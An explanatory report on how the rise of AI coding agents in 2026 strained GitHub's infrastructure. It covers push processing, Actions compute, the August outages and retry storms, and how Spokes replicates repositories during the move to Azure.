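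After projects adopted agents, review depth rose by 5.3%. The number of human contributors did not change significantly, but newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points. Vaughan attributes the fall to agents doing the small, easy tasks that beginners used to start with. The effect on review is modest for a single project, but it comes on top of any increase in the number of pull requests.

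Maintainers of open-source projects are hit hardest, since anyone can send them a proposal. By February 2026, GitHub was acknowledging the problem publicly. In a post described in @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか？* (2026), it discussed "AI slop", large volumes of poor and inaccurate contributions that often take longer to fix than to rewrite. GitHub compared the flood to a denial-of-service attack on human attention, referring to attacks that knock a website offline by sending it more requests than it can answer. Some projects have taken action. QGIS, which makes free mapping software, imposed a moratorium on AI-assisted contributions, partly because of the pressure on its maintainers, according to Niaura (2026), in *Developer Trends October 2026*.

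In response, GitHub now lets maintainers cap the number of open pull requests from any user without write access, accept pull requests only from established collaborators, or turn them off entirely, Help Net Security reports. These controls reduce the number of pull requests but don't separate good ones from bad, so a careful newcomer faces the same limits as someone submitting agent output they haven't read.

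They also don't help teams whose own members run the agents. GitHub offers these teams tools that speed up review, such as stacked pull requests, which split a large change into a series of small ones that reviewers can read in order. More than 264,000 people used stacked pull requests between the preview release on 30 July and the end of September. Use of AI-assisted code review rose by over 90% in a year.

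## Why does a push need so much computing?

Most of the computing happens after GitHub stores a push, when dozens of its internal jobs process the new commits and automatic systems repeatedly read the repository to test and scan it. Storing the push itself takes little computing. GitHub's load therefore depends more on how often people and agents push than on how much code they write.

### The path of a push

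When the programmer from the calendar example pushes the corrected spelling of "February", GitHub's server first sends the laptop a summary of what it already has, so the laptop can send only the missing objects. Objects are the file contents, folder listings and commits that make up a repository. The laptop puts the missing ones in a packfile, which the server has to read and check.

GitHub's *Improving Git push times through faster server side hooks* (2022) describes two of the checks. One makes sure that no object is larger than 100 megabytes, and the other that any large files the project keeps outside Git have finished uploading. Because these checks run on every push, small delays add up. GitHub rewrote them and cut their 99th-percentile time, which only one push in a hundred exceeds, by 95%.

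GitHub also has to check that the programmer is allowed to write to the branch. In many repositories, it searches the new code for passwords and access keys. @IT reports that GitHub ran 5.8 billion of these scans in the Octoverse year, about four times as many as in 2025. That is roughly one scan for every three pushes.

A proxy, a server that sits between users and storage, then copies the push to several file servers. Most repositories have five replicas, according to ServerNews's summary of White and Dye's October engineering post, *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* (2026). GitHub therefore writes about five megabytes for each megabyte sent from the laptop, and the replicas must agree on the result before it accepts the push.

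The programmer now sees that the push has succeeded, but GitHub still has most of the work to do. GitHub reported in 2024 that each push directly triggers more than 60 pieces of program logic across 20 services. It sends a message about the push to at least 15 separate groups of jobs, which handle pull requests, Actions, search, security, notifications, wikis and other features.

| Step | What GitHub's systems do | Main demand |
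|---|---|---|
| Receipt | read and check the packfile | network, processor |
| Replication | copy the data to several file servers | network, disk |
| Records | write the push to a database and update any pull request | disk, processor |
| Test merges | try combining the branch with the main version | processor, disk |
| Webhooks | send automatic messages about the push to other programs | network |
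| Search | update the index of the project's code | processor, disk |
| Security scans | look for leaked secrets and known kinds of flaw | processor, disk |
| Actions jobs | fetch the code, build the program and run its tests | mostly processor, also network and disk |

The last column follows from the kind of work in each step, not from measurements by GitHub.

GitHub used to run all the follow-up work for a push as one long job, so a failure near the start could stop everything after it. GitHub then split the work into parallel jobs, and the typical time to update a pull request fell from about three seconds to two. The share of pushes processed completely rose from 99.897% to at least 99.999%. At September's volume, about 3.5 million pushes a month would have missed some step at the old rate, compared with at most about 34,000 at the new rate. Running the jobs in parallel finishes the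 work sooner but doesn't reduce the total computing.

The same account allows a rough estimate of that total. GitHub was then receiving about 500 million pushes in 30 days, or 17 million a day. Its new system ran about 300 million operations a day that no longer depended on a particular database. That makes about 18 operations per push, not counting those that still needed the database. At the same rate, the pushes in September 2026 would have caused about 2 billion operations a day.

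### Test merges and tidying up

Test merges can multiply the work further. When a programmer pushes to a pull request, GitHub tries merging the branch into the main version so it can warn of conflicts. It also tries a rebase, which replays the branch's commits onto the newest main version. GitHub's *Stretching Spokes* (2017) explains that a push to the main branch triggers both tests for every active pull request aimed at that branch. In some repositories, a single push led to more than a hundred reference updates.

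Each update took about a third of a second in 2017, so a long series of them could keep a repository busy for around 30 seconds. GitHub responded by combining some of these updates and letting users' own changes go first.

The number of tests depends on the number of open pull requests multiplied by the number of merges. A project with 20 open pull requests and 10 merges a day needs about 200 rounds of tests a day. If agents quadruple both numbers, it needs about 3,200, or 16 times as many. GitHub may have found ways to skip or postpone some of these tests since 2017, but the example shows how the load can grow much faster than the number of changes.

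Repositories also need regular maintenance. Pushes add packfiles, and the more packfiles a repository has, the more of them a server may have to search to find an object. GitHub's *Scaling monorepo maintenance* (2021) explains that the company's maintenance job rewrote a repository's entire contents into one packfile. This made lookups faster and let Git store more objects as differences from similar ones, but it took a lot of computing, and GitHub was working on methods that needed less.

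Clean-up also takes computing power. To find data that no branch or tag uses any more, Git starts at every branch and tag and follows the history backwards, marking each object it reaches. The Linux repository had nearly nine million objects when GitHub's *Scaling Git's garbage collection* (2022) described the process. Agents that create and abandon many branches leave more unused data behind.

### Why reads outnumber writes

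One push can trigger thousands of additional reads by CI and code-scanning systems, according to GitHub's engineers, cited by Kumari. A read can be anything from looking up the latest commit on a branch to downloading a whole repository.

The programmer sends the February correction once, but many systems then fetch it. If the project tests the calendar program on three operating systems, each with four versions of a programming language, it runs 12 jobs, and each job usually starts on a clean machine and has to fetch the code again. Security scanners, deployment tools and colleagues' laptops fetch it too. If a test fails, the programmer pushes a repair and all of this happens again.

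White and Dye put the ratio at between 100 and 1,000 reads per write for most repositories, ServerNews reports. In 2017, GitHub gave it as about 100 to 1. "Thousands" of reads per push can fit the newer range because one push can cause several writes, since GitHub creates its own references for test merges. "Thousands" also describes what a push can cause, not the average.

Another figure from White and Dye's post suggests an average near the top of the range. Spokes, GitHub's existing system for replicating repositories, handles more than 100 billion operations a day, or about 900 for each of September's 112 million daily pushes. Not every operation is a read, and the 100 billion figure may not come from September, so this is only a rough check on the ratio.

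Downloading large repositories also takes a lot of bandwidth. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes Anthropic's engineers on the company's main repository, from which CI systems check out code about 25 million times a day. A compressed working copy is over 25 gigabytes, so downloading it in full each time would transfer more than 600 petabytes a day. GitHub's entire addition of 50 terabits per second could carry about 540 petabytes a day at full rate. Anthropic avoided most of that traffic by keeping copies closer to the machines that needed them, and at one point ran several hundred internal mirrors.

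According to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026), Anthropic merged more than 30,000 changes a day into that repository in September. If the two figures come from the same period, that is about 800 checkouts per merged change. GitLab, which competes with GitHub and is building a system for this kind of work, also says that a call to an agent can move 5 to 10 gigabytes of data and need over 30 seconds of setup to answer one question. Those figures describe large repositories, not typical ones.

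Adding machines doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Engineers at Datadog, which makes monitoring software, found that fetches by CI, deployment, auditing and security services were overloading their Git servers. They tried larger machines, more capacity and separate servers for some repositories, but each improvement lasted only a week or two.

### A person and an agent

A person who spends a day on a new feature for the calendar program might push three times. An agent that saves its work to GitHub after every step might push 40 times for the same feature. At 900 storage operations per push, the person causes 2,700 operations and the agent causes 36,000, even if the finished code is identical. The tests may also run 40 times instead of three.

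Pushing less often would avoid much of this computing. If an agent makes 40 commits on its own machine and sends them together, GitHub checks and processes one push. But many agents run on temporary cloud machines, and any work they haven't sent elsewhere disappears with the machine. Frequent pushes also let a person follow the agent's progress or send its work to another agent.

Some developers want agents to save even more often. In *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour*, Rickard proposes giving every parallel agent its own branch and saving a snapshot to Git after each of its turns. Rickard is building a Git server for this purpose, and so has a stake in the idea. GitHub's average push still contains about two commits, so the rise of agents has not noticeably increased the number of commits per push.

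### Minutes, runs and jobs

GitHub reports the use of Actions in runs, jobs and minutes. A run is one execution of a project's automatic procedure, such as "build the calendar program and test it". Each run consists of one or more jobs, which can run on different machines at the same time. Minutes measure how long the jobs take.

If the calendar project's 12 test jobs take five minutes each, GitHub counts one run, 12 jobs and 60 minutes, though the programmer may wait only five minutes for the result.

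| Period | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 500 million a week | minutes |
| 2025 | 1 billion a week | minutes |
| Part of one week, April 2026 | 2.1 billion | minutes |
| Year to September 2026 | about 1,440 a second, or 124 million a day | jobs |
| September 2026 | 3.26 billion a month, or 109 million a day | runs |

The figures for minutes come from Daigle's statement in Willison, those for jobs from @IT's account of Octoverse, and those for runs from Kumari. The three measures can't form a single series, but all of them grew quickly, and jobs more than tripled in a year.

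The job figure implies fewer than 42 million jobs a day in the previous Octoverse year. A summary of De St Paer-Gotch's *Let's talk about GitHub Actions* gives 71 million a day. The higher figure may cover a busier period or include the bots that Octoverse leaves out.

Dividing April's minutes by the yearly average of 124 million jobs a day gives about two and a half minutes per job. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, since April probably had fewer jobs than average, with most of the year's growth coming later. Either way, most jobs are short, and for each one GitHub has to prepare a machine, fetch the code and clean up afterwards to run a few minutes of testing.

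### What 4 million cores could do

Four million cores running continuously for 30 days would provide 172.8 billion core-minutes, where a core-minute is one core working for one minute. There were 3.35 billion pushes in September, so that is about 52 core-minutes per push.

This is an upper bound on how much computing the new capacity could have used for each push. GitHub needs spare cores for peaks and failures, and some of the new machines may not have been running for the whole month. The cores may also serve web pages, search and other services that people use without pushing anything. Nor could they all work at full efficiency, because a processor's performance gets worse as it becomes busier. GitHub's performance engineers have studied this effect for capacity planning. The bound also excludes the work done by the company's older machines.

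A second estimate starts from Actions. There are 10,080 minutes in a week, so 2.1 billion minutes of jobs would keep at least 208,000 machines busy on average. The average was probably higher, because Daigle gave the 2.1 billion figure on Friday 3 April, before the week was over. But some jobs run on customers' own computers, and if Daigle's figure includes those, GitHub needed fewer machines.

GitHub's standard Linux machines for Actions have had two virtual cores for private projects and four for public ones. At those sizes, 208,000 machines would have between 417,000 and 833,000 cores. Customers can also choose larger machines, which would raise the total.

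By September the need was probably greater. If minutes grew fourfold from their 2025 level, as runs did over the year, Actions used about 4 billion minutes a week. That would keep nearly 400,000 machines busy, with a total of 0.8 million to 1.6 million cores, or 10 to 20 core-minutes per push. Weekday peaks would need considerably more.

El Español lists computing for Actions separately, which suggests that the 4 million added cores do not include the machines that run Actions. The press accounts do not settle the matter, however, and in April Daigle described the growth of Actions and then wrote that GitHub was therefore "pushing incredibly hard on more CPUs", in a passage that the user eddyg copied in full on the forum Hacker News.

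The size of the expansion also suggests that file servers were not the only reason for it. Spokes handles 100 billion operations a day, or about 1.2 million a second. If the 4 million new cores did nothing else, each operation could use about three and a half seconds of a core's time. Downloading a huge repository might need that much, but looking up a branch or a file should take a small fraction of a second. Much of the new capacity must therefore do other work or stand in reserve. Actions is the most likely use, because building and testing programs takes minutes, but the web application, search and GitHub's own cloud agents also need processors.

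### What the storage figure includes

GitHub says it stored more than 18.6 petabytes of Git data in September 2022. It added 160 petabytes in 2026, which is 8.6 times that figure, but the comparison depends on whether the earlier figure counts replicas.

If the earlier storage figure counted each repository once, five replicas would have needed 93 petabytes, and the new storage is only 1.7 times that. If the earlier figure already included every replica, the new storage is 8.6 times as large. GitHub's *Introducing DGit* (2016) describes an earlier version of the system with three replicas per repository, so the number of copies has changed too.

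New code probably accounts for only part of the 160 petabytes of added storage. That total comes to nearly 9 megabytes for each of the Octoverse year's 17.9 billion pushes, or 1.8 megabytes for each of five replicas. Most source code is text, and a typical change is far smaller than that. Some of the space must hold existing data copied to new locations, since ServerNews reports that most repositories now have two of their five replicas in Azure. Databases, search indexes and the disks of test machines may take up more of the space.

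Storage speed matters as much as storage size. Even displaying a project's history can require a server to load thousands of objects in sequence, according to GitHub. Each commit contains the identifier of the one before it, so the server can't find the next object until it has read the current one. Reading 5,000 objects takes half a second if each read takes a tenth of a millisecond, but 25 seconds if each takes five milliseconds.

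### Why AI chips don't help much

Because each step depends on the last, the work also suits ordinary processors. AI chips are fast because they perform the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers at once. A server has to make many small decisions in order when it follows a project's history, compares two versions of a file or determines whether a branch will merge. Most of the programs that Actions builds and tests are also written for ordinary processors and wouldn't run on an AI chip without major changes.

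Simple, repetitive work can run very fast on an ordinary processor. GitHub's code search treats capital and small letters as the same, so it converts all the text to one form. GitHub's engineers got a single core to do this conversion at more than 45 gibibytes (about 48 gigabytes) a second.

AI chips run AI code review, but server processors store and test code changes, and their workload grows as AI models get better at producing those changes. GitHub was expanding during a wider shortage of server processors, and it also faced supply problems and limits on electricity in and around its own data centres.

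## Why did GitHub fail as traffic grew?

GitHub failed because some components reached their limits before engineers expanded them. Many services shared those components, so one overload could disrupt much of the site. But overload triggered only seven of the 28 incidents that GitHub described from May to August 2026. Most of the others came from faulty settings, software errors or outside suppliers.

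### A tenfold plan, then a thirtyfold one

In October 2025, GitHub began carrying out a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale, Vlad Fedorov, its chief technology officer, wrote in *An update on GitHub availability* (2026). The main reason he gave was the use of AI agents, which had accelerated sharply since the second half of December. Monthly totals had peaked at 90 million merged pull requests, 1.4 billion commits and 20 million new repositories.

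The thirtyfold figure was a design target and didn't mean buying thirty times as many servers. Even the tenfold target was probably high enough for the first year, since pushes in September 2026 were 4.9 times the number a year earlier. GitHub's difficulty was adding capacity in time to every component that needed it. In its report on May's incidents, GitHub said it had more than doubled its effective capacity in four months.

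Databases were among the first bottlenecks. GitHub moved webhooks out of MySQL, its main database software. It redesigned the cache that tracks logged-in users and reworked its identity and permission checks to use fewer database queries. It also began rolling out login tokens that a server can verify without a database lookup each time.

These fixes reduced the load on the databases, but the services that handle each pull request still depended on one another, so a delay in one could slow the rest. GitHub therefore started separating Git and Actions from its other workloads.

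### Software faults and overloads in the spring

The two incidents that prompted Fedorov's post happened within five days of each other and had little in common. The first, on 23 April, was a software fault in the merge queue, a feature that lines up approved pull requests and merges them in order. When the queue merged more than one pull request as a group and the project used "squash" merging, which combines each pull request's commits into one, later merges could undo earlier ones. In the calendar program, for example, merging a new test could have restored the misspelling of "February". The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. Git still held all the commits, but GitHub could not safely repair every main branch automatically.

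On 27 April, GitHub's search system became overloaded, probably because of an attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Lists of issues and pull requests that relied on search came up empty, but Git kept working. GitHub did not attribute the overload to coding agents.

Another failure that month did involve agents, but excess traffic didn't cause it. On 9 April, a bug in GitHub's rate limiting, which is meant to hold back excessive requests, delayed about 84% of attempts to start a Copilot agent session. Waits reached 54 minutes, up from the usual 15 to 40 seconds, according to GitHub's April availability report (2026).

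In May, attempts to add capacity and repair earlier faults caused more failures. On 5 May, GitHub was starting more machines for Actions in its East US region when it hit an internal limit, and about 13.5% of jobs requesting a standard machine failed. The repair introduced bad configuration data, and the next morning about 17% failed.

That afternoon, people couldn't start new review discussions on pull requests for nearly four hours. GitHub had run out of ID numbers in a database table that stored them in 32 bits, a limit of about 4.3 billion values. Its engineers had moved the main table to 64 bits but missed a second table used for lookups. Growth determined when the numbers ran out, but GitHub could have predicted the date by monitoring the table.

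### The outage of 17 August

GitHub's first big failure of August came on the 6th, when it replaced some running copies of an Actions service during a routine update. The remaining copies were already close to their limits and couldn't handle the extra work. The disruption to Actions lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes, partly because a bug kept assigning machines jobs that were no longer valid, according to GitHub's August availability report (2026).

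The outage of 17 August was shorter but affected far more services. It began in Central US, the Azure region GitHub had been moving its traffic to. Many of GitHub's services there run with a "sidecar", a helper program that handles the service's network connections. When traffic rises, an automatic system is supposed to start more copies of both the service and its sidecar.

That day, traffic reached a new peak and a sidecar hit its limit on simultaneous requests. The scaling policy tracked load on the main service but not on the sidecar. For example, if a service were using 40% of its processor, the policy would not add capacity, even if the sidecar could not accept another request.

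Requests backed up, and four load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, ran out of capacity for network connections. They carried login checks for many parts of GitHub, so even services with enough computing power of their own began returning errors. Programs then retried their failed requests, adding load to the same equipment. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, as did roughly half of archive and raw-file downloads.

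| Time on 17 August (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:28 | errors begin |
| 13:40 | GitHub announces an incident |
| 16:36 | most services have recovered |
| about 18:03 | Actions recovers |
| 21:02 | the service that issues Copilot's login tokens recovers |
| 21:15 | the incident ends |

The times come from GitHub's status report on the outage (2026), which gives the total as 7 hours and 47 minutes. GitHub's monthly report gives 7 hours and 35 minutes because it counts from the first public notice.

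Engineers restored most services by moving some traffic to Northern Virginia and, at the same time, stopping the load-balancing software on the four overloaded machines. But slow replies from one internal address had triggered a bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, that made the editor request Copilot tokens repeatedly. Requests rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. GitHub reduced its own retries, blocked the token requests and then let them back in gradually. Scrapers, which download content in bulk, also slowed the recovery by sending traffic to GitHub's download servers.

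GitHub promised to account for sidecars in its scaling policies, check the related limits, monitor its load balancers better and fix the VS Code bug. It also promised stronger safeguards for moving traffic between regions.

GitHub's two explanations for the August 17 outage look contradictory. The status report attributes the outage to a "misconfigured policy", and ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements* repeats this explanation. In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), Fedorov wrote that no code or configuration change had caused the outage and called it a capacity failure. Both can be true if the policy had been wrong for some time and the new traffic peak exposed it. But Fedorov's description leaves out the mistake that stopped GitHub from using more capacity when it needed it.

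### How a retry storm works

Programs often repeat a failed request because many failures last only a moment. During an overload, these repeated requests add work when a service can least handle it, which can produce a retry storm.

Suppose a login service can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,100 new ones a second. If programs retry each failed request up to three times, the total climbs to about 2,220 a second. The overloaded service also uses capacity on requests whose senders have given up. If that cuts its useful answers to 600 a second, it can stay overloaded even after new requests fall to 900 a second, which it could normally handle.

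| Retry rule | Total load from 1,100 new requests, with 1,000 answered | Total load from 900 new requests, with 600 answered | Does the service recover at 900? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 1,100 | 900 | yes |
| Up to three retries each | 2,220 | 2,500 | no |
| One retry each | 1,430 | 1,420 | no |
| Retries limited to 10% of new requests | 1,210 | 990 | yes |

These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. The service recovers if the total falls below the 1,000 requests a second it can handle when healthy.

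A retry limit sets how many times a program may repeat one request. In this example, cutting the limit from three to one removes much of the extra load, but not enough. A retry budget, as in the last row, caps total retries across all requests. When only a few requests fail, programs can repeat nearly all of them, but when thousands fail, the budget blocks most retries.

Varying the timeouts spreads out retries after a burst. If 1,000 requests get stuck in the same second and every program waits exactly five seconds before trying again, all 1,000 return together. If the waits range from 5 to 15 seconds, about 100 return each second, which gives the service a chance to handle them.

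Retries also multiply when several layers make them. If an app tries a request four times and GitHub's gateway makes four attempts for each try, one click can produce 16 attempts. GitHub had retries at both levels on 17 August. Fedorov promised consistent limits, budgets and varied timeouts between its services.

*What Broke GitHub on August 17* (2026), by the monitoring company StatusCake, argues that the first failure was contained and that retries made it worse. This is consistent with what happened to Copilot, whose token service took over four hours longer to recover than most of the site. But the article understates the first failure, which had already spread well beyond one component. GitHub had some warning of the danger from retries. On 12 August 2025, queues of them overwhelmed load balancers and disrupted search, according to GitHub's availability report for that month.

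### Growth, late planning or old engineering?

From May to August, GitHub explained each of the 28 incidents in its monthly reports. The next table sorts them by the main cause GitHub gave. Where it gave several, choosing the main one took some judgement.

| Main cause | Incidents | Total duration |
|---|---|---|
| Too much load | 7 | 34 hours |
| Adding capacity, or a fixed limit running out | 3 | 8 hours |
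| Settings, software or maintenance faults | 13 | 28 hours |
| Outside suppliers | 5 | 18 hours |

Overload accounts for a quarter of the incidents but nearly two-fifths of the hours. The hours don't reflect how many people each incident affected. Some of the 13 faults in the third row were severe. On 26 May, for example, an automated system suspended the account that Actions uses to run jobs, and no new runs could start for more than an hour and a half.

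Agents probably caused much of the traffic growth behind the August peaks, since they account for at least half of the recent growth in pull requests. GitHub hasn't said what share of the traffic they produced on the days it failed. Abusive anonymous traffic caused one of the seven overloads, on 8 June (GitHub's June availability report, 2026).

Fedorov wrote that growth "explains the pressure on our systems, but it does not excuse these outages", and admitted that GitHub had failed to enlarge critical components before demand exceeded their capacity. By then GitHub had added more than 3 million CPU cores and 120 petabytes of fast storage in 2026. That is about three-quarters of the total it announced in October, so a site-wide shortage of machines can't be the full explanation.

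The move to Azure both helped and hurt. The Actions service, which failed on 6 August, was still in GitHub's own data centres, where electricity limited how much hardware the company could add. GitHub hadn't prioritised moving Actions because the service could usually queue work when something went wrong, according to GitHub's July availability report (2026). The 17 August failure started in the new Azure region, which had handled over half of the main application's read traffic at its July peak.

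Earlier, after a stability incident on 21 May, GitHub had stopped increasing its Azure traffic for about a month. Azure's own outages can also disrupt GitHub. One on 29 October 2025 affected several GitHub services for around nine hours, according to IncidentHub (2026), which tracks cloud failures.

*1 month, 5 outages*, from the technology site The Stack, puts more blame on the underlying design. It argues that GitHub runs too close to capacity and that too many busy services share the same databases. It adds that switching to a backup database under pressure rarely fixes things at once. The 26 August incident fits this account well. A burst of events overwhelmed a shared database that Actions needed, and switching to a replica helped only partly. GitHub had no automatic limit on incoming work, so engineers had to slow it by hand.

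GitHub blames the 20 August incident on a regional failure at a database supplier, although The Stack attributes it to a burst of events. A supplier also caused the 27 August failure, which affected a single AI model. The Stack therefore goes too far when it traces all five August incidents to strain on GitHub's infrastructure.

GitHub's repairs are good evidence that older engineering problems contributed to the failures. In August, it moved 24 tables off its oldest shared database and took about a million queries a second off that database's replicas. Removing or improving wasteful queries saved another 59,000 seconds of database work an hour, equivalent to about 16 queries running continuously. Peter Zaitsev, co-founder of Percona, told The Stack that such queries tend to build up as applications change. Percona sells database services, but GitHub's savings support his point.

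GitHub also hadn't fixed some known weaknesses. In November 2025, it said it was speeding up work to eliminate manually managed security certificates. In July 2026, Actions jobs were delayed for nearly five hours because another manually deployed certificate had expired, not because traffic had grown.

Late planning and shared components explain the worst August outages better than growth alone does. The new traffic peaks would have done less harm if the affected services had more spare capacity, and an overload in one service would have been less damaging if fewer others had depended on it.

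### Did reliability improve?

Reliability had not clearly improved by the end of October. GitHub's monthly reports list an average of four incidents a month from October 2025 to March 2026, according to counts in the April report, and almost seven a month from April to October. *GitHub Outage History* (2026), from the independent site Pingoru, lists many more, using notices copied from GitHub's status page.

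| Month in 2026 | Incidents in GitHub's report | Incidents listed by Pingoru | Hours with an open incident, per Pingoru |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 10 | 27 | 135 |
| May | 9 | 22 | 34 |
| June | 6 | 24 | 54 |
| July | 8 | 27 | 43 |
| August | 5 | 27 | 75 |
| September | 2 | 14 | 46 |
| October | 8 | 25 | 54 |

April was by far the worst month by hours, and the months after it showed no steady improvement. Pingoru recorded 131 hours from May to July and 175 from August to October. Traffic was growing quickly, so even holding failures steady would have been an achievement, though little comfort to a team that couldn't release its software.

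The counts are imperfect. In April, GitHub promised to announce small incidents as well as large ones, which may have raised the later figures. Pingoru's monthly counts add up to 166, but it reports a total of 201. GitHub's monthly reports also omit some short failures. On 21 August, a software defect made Git over SSH, a common way to connect, unavailable to most users for about four minutes, according to Pingoru's *GitHub incident* (2026). GitHub's August report omits this outage.

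GitHub's uptime percentages can understate the disruption users experienced. GitHub counts 30% of the time in a partial outage as downtime and none of the time when a service is "degraded", according to *Bringing more transparency to GitHub's status page*. If a service had a partial outage for all 467 minutes of the 17 August incident, GitHub would count 140 of them. That would give 99.89% uptime over 90 days, compared with 99.64% if every minute counted.

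GitHub's reliability appears to have been getting worse already before the summer. *GitHub SLA Tracker* (2026), which is unofficial, estimates that uptime for pull requests fell from 99.90% in the last quarter of 2025 to 99.67% in the first quarter of 2026, and that uptime for Git and Actions also fell. The tracker works from incident notices and has to estimate how many requests failed, so small differences mean little.

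The best evidence that the new capacity helped comes from September. Jakub Oleksy, a senior vice-president of software engineering at GitHub, reported only two incidents that month in *GitHub availability report* (2026), despite record traffic. Even so, GitHub's status page listed a major outage of pull requests on 13 September, and Oleksy later reported eight incidents for October.

Some of October's problems resembled earlier ones. On 21 October, heavy load on the system that passes events between services delayed pull request updates and webhooks. The next day, errors in search and pull requests began to fall after GitHub added capacity. On 27 October, engineers were moving database tables while a scheduled job was deleting about 59 million records from one of them. The copy fell behind, and some apps' Git requests failed because GitHub couldn't find their installation records.

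## Why could GitHub not simply add more file servers?

GitHub did add file servers, but more servers don't help a single busy repository accept pushes faster. Each extra copy of a repository makes downloads easier to serve but tends to slow pushes, because every server that holds a copy takes part in every push. GitHub was also short of electricity around its existing data centres, so it had to put many of the new servers about 1,600 kilometres away, and that distance slows every push further.

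### Objects and references

Git names each object by its hash, a long string of letters and digits computed from the object's contents. Changing one letter in a file produces a completely different hash. GitHub compares the collection of objects to a database table with two columns, one for the name and one for the contents.

When the programmer corrects "February" in the calendar program, Git stores the corrected file as a new object with a new name. The folder listing includes the file's object name, so Git has to create a new listing too, and the new commit points to that listing. Git keeps the old objects, so it can still show the program as it was last month.

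Keeping a full copy after every small change would waste a lot of space, so packfiles store many objects as lists of differences from similar ones. In GitHub's example, the main folder listing for one release of Git takes up about 19 kilobytes, or 14 after ordinary compression, but only 50 bytes as a list of differences from the previous listing.

References, unlike objects, can change. The branch "fix-february" may point to one commit on Monday and another on Tuesday.

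This difference matters when several servers hold the same repository. Objects with the same name have the same contents, so it makes no difference which server receives one first, but the order of updates to references can matter. Suppose two agents start from the same commit on the main branch and push different changes at the same moment. If one server handles the first agent's push first and another handles the second agent's first, the main branch will point to different commits on the two servers. To prevent this, all the servers must process the two pushes in the same order. One push then succeeds, and the other agent has to fetch the new version and try again.

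Only the references, a tiny part of the data, need this strict ordering. As Cursor explains, a push consists of a packfile and a short instruction to move one or more references. The new commits stay invisible until the references move, so a host can send the packfile to all its servers at once and coordinate them only for the instruction.

### How Spokes handles a read and a write

GitHub once kept its file servers in pairs, with one active server and one spare. If the active server failed, a person had to confirm the fault before the spare took over. GitHub's engineers also tried several kinds of shared network disk, but these were too slow for Git, which reads small pieces of data from all over its files. Spokes, which GitHub announced in 2016 as DGit, instead keeps complete copies of each repository on the fast local disks of several servers.

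Reads are simple because each replica has the whole repository, so any of them can answer alone. Spokes lists the up-to-date replicas in order of preference. It now favours a replica in the same region and availability zone (a part of a cloud region with its own power and cooling) as the request, according to ServerNews. If that server doesn't respond, the next one on the list can take over. When GitHub moved from pairs of servers to three replicas, each repository could handle nearly three times as much traffic, GitHub reported.

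A write involves all the replicas. GitHub's *Building resilience in Spokes* and Cursor's account together give roughly these steps for a push to a repository with five replicas:

1. A proxy sends the packfile to all five servers, which store the new objects.
2. Spokes locks the repository on a majority of the replicas, which means at least three. No other write can lock a majority at the same time, so writes have to take turns.
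3. Each server checks that "fix-february" still points to the commit it pointed to before the push, and replies that it can or can't move the branch.
4. If a majority can, Spokes sends a message telling the servers to get ready and then another telling them to make the change. The extra message allows the servers to recover if the machine coordinating them fails halfway through.
5. Spokes releases the lock and confirms the push to the programmer's laptop.

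If a server gets a different result from the majority, Spokes stops using that server for the repository until Spokes repairs its copy. On a typical day in 2016, this happened after a few dozen of the many millions of writes. Usually one server had been too busy to answer in time, and it nearly always caught up within a minute or two.

If Spokes can't reach a majority, it rejects the push, but people can still read the repository. GitHub chose this because it would rather reject a push than accept one and later lose it.

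### Why more replicas can slow a push

Spokes waits for a reply from every healthy replica until a time limit runs out, ServerNews reports, even though the majority rule requires only three replies out of five. A push therefore takes as long as the slowest healthy server, up to that limit.

The more servers there are, the more likely one of them is to be slow. The following table assumes that each server is slow for 1% of pushes, independently of the others.

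| Replicas | Majority | Pushes delayed by at least one slow server |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3% |
| 5 | 3 | 5% |
| 20 | 11 | 18% |
| 100 | 51 | 63% |

In practice, servers often slow down at the same time, because a heavy push can burden all of them at once. The real increase would then be less steep.

Each replica also has to do its own packfile maintenance. Cursor warns that if this work accidentally starts on two of a repository's servers at once, the repository can easily fail over, meaning its traffic has to switch to other servers. Cursor is building a competing service, so it has an interest in pointing out Spokes' faults, but its explanation of why distance and extra replicas slow writes matches GitHub's.

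Agents also create many small repositories that nobody uses again, but Spokes still keeps several full copies of each one. In GitHub's busiest month up to April 2026, users and agents created 20 million new repositories. At five replicas each, that would be 100 million new copies, most of them idle.

For the site as a whole, though, adding servers works well. In 2016, GitHub described how Spokes moved randomly chosen repositories onto new machines until the load evened out, with no planning needed. Most repositories are far below the write limit. Even if GitHub had only 500 million repositories, the 3.35 billion pushes of September 2026 would average fewer than seven per repository that month. The lock is a problem for the few repositories that receive several pushes every second.

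GitLab's *Scaling Git* describes a similar difficulty in GitLab's system, which has the same kind of design. The servers that answer requests also hold the authoritative copy of each repository, so it is hard to add storage without adding computing power, or computing power without storage.

### Moving the repositories to Azure

GitHub's own data centres are in Virginia, and by the autumn of 2025 they had little room to grow. Fedorov told staff in an internal memo that GitHub had few ways to add capacity in Northern Virginia, according to Next's *GitHub migrera vers Azure « au cours des 24 prochains mois »*. In Windows Report's *GitHub is Finally Migrating to Azure Servers, Ending Years of Independence*, Fedorov calls the ability to scale for AI "existential for GitHub" and presents Azure as the way to get it.

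GitHub planned to finish most of the move within 12 months and leave the old data centres within 18, with six more months in reserve. Fedorov acknowledged that GitHub had announced moves to Azure before, and warned that such a migration is more likely to fail the longer it takes.

A year later, White and Dye explained how GitHub had moved its repositories. According to ServerNews's summary of their post, GitHub moved when and how it did because agents had brought rapid growth in traffic, electricity was strictly limited in and around its data centres, and supply-chain problems made equipment hard to get. GitHub decided to move the data and services first and redesign the storage system afterwards. This let it use Azure's capacity sooner but meant extending Spokes over a long distance.

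GitHub placed the first replica of a repository in Azure's Central US region in August 2025. By 21 October 2026, most repositories had two of their five replicas in Azure, which was handling about half of all Git traffic. Spokes sends requests to a nearby replica when it can, so traffic shifts gradually as the replicas move. Once a repository's last replica leaves a region, that region stops receiving requests for it.

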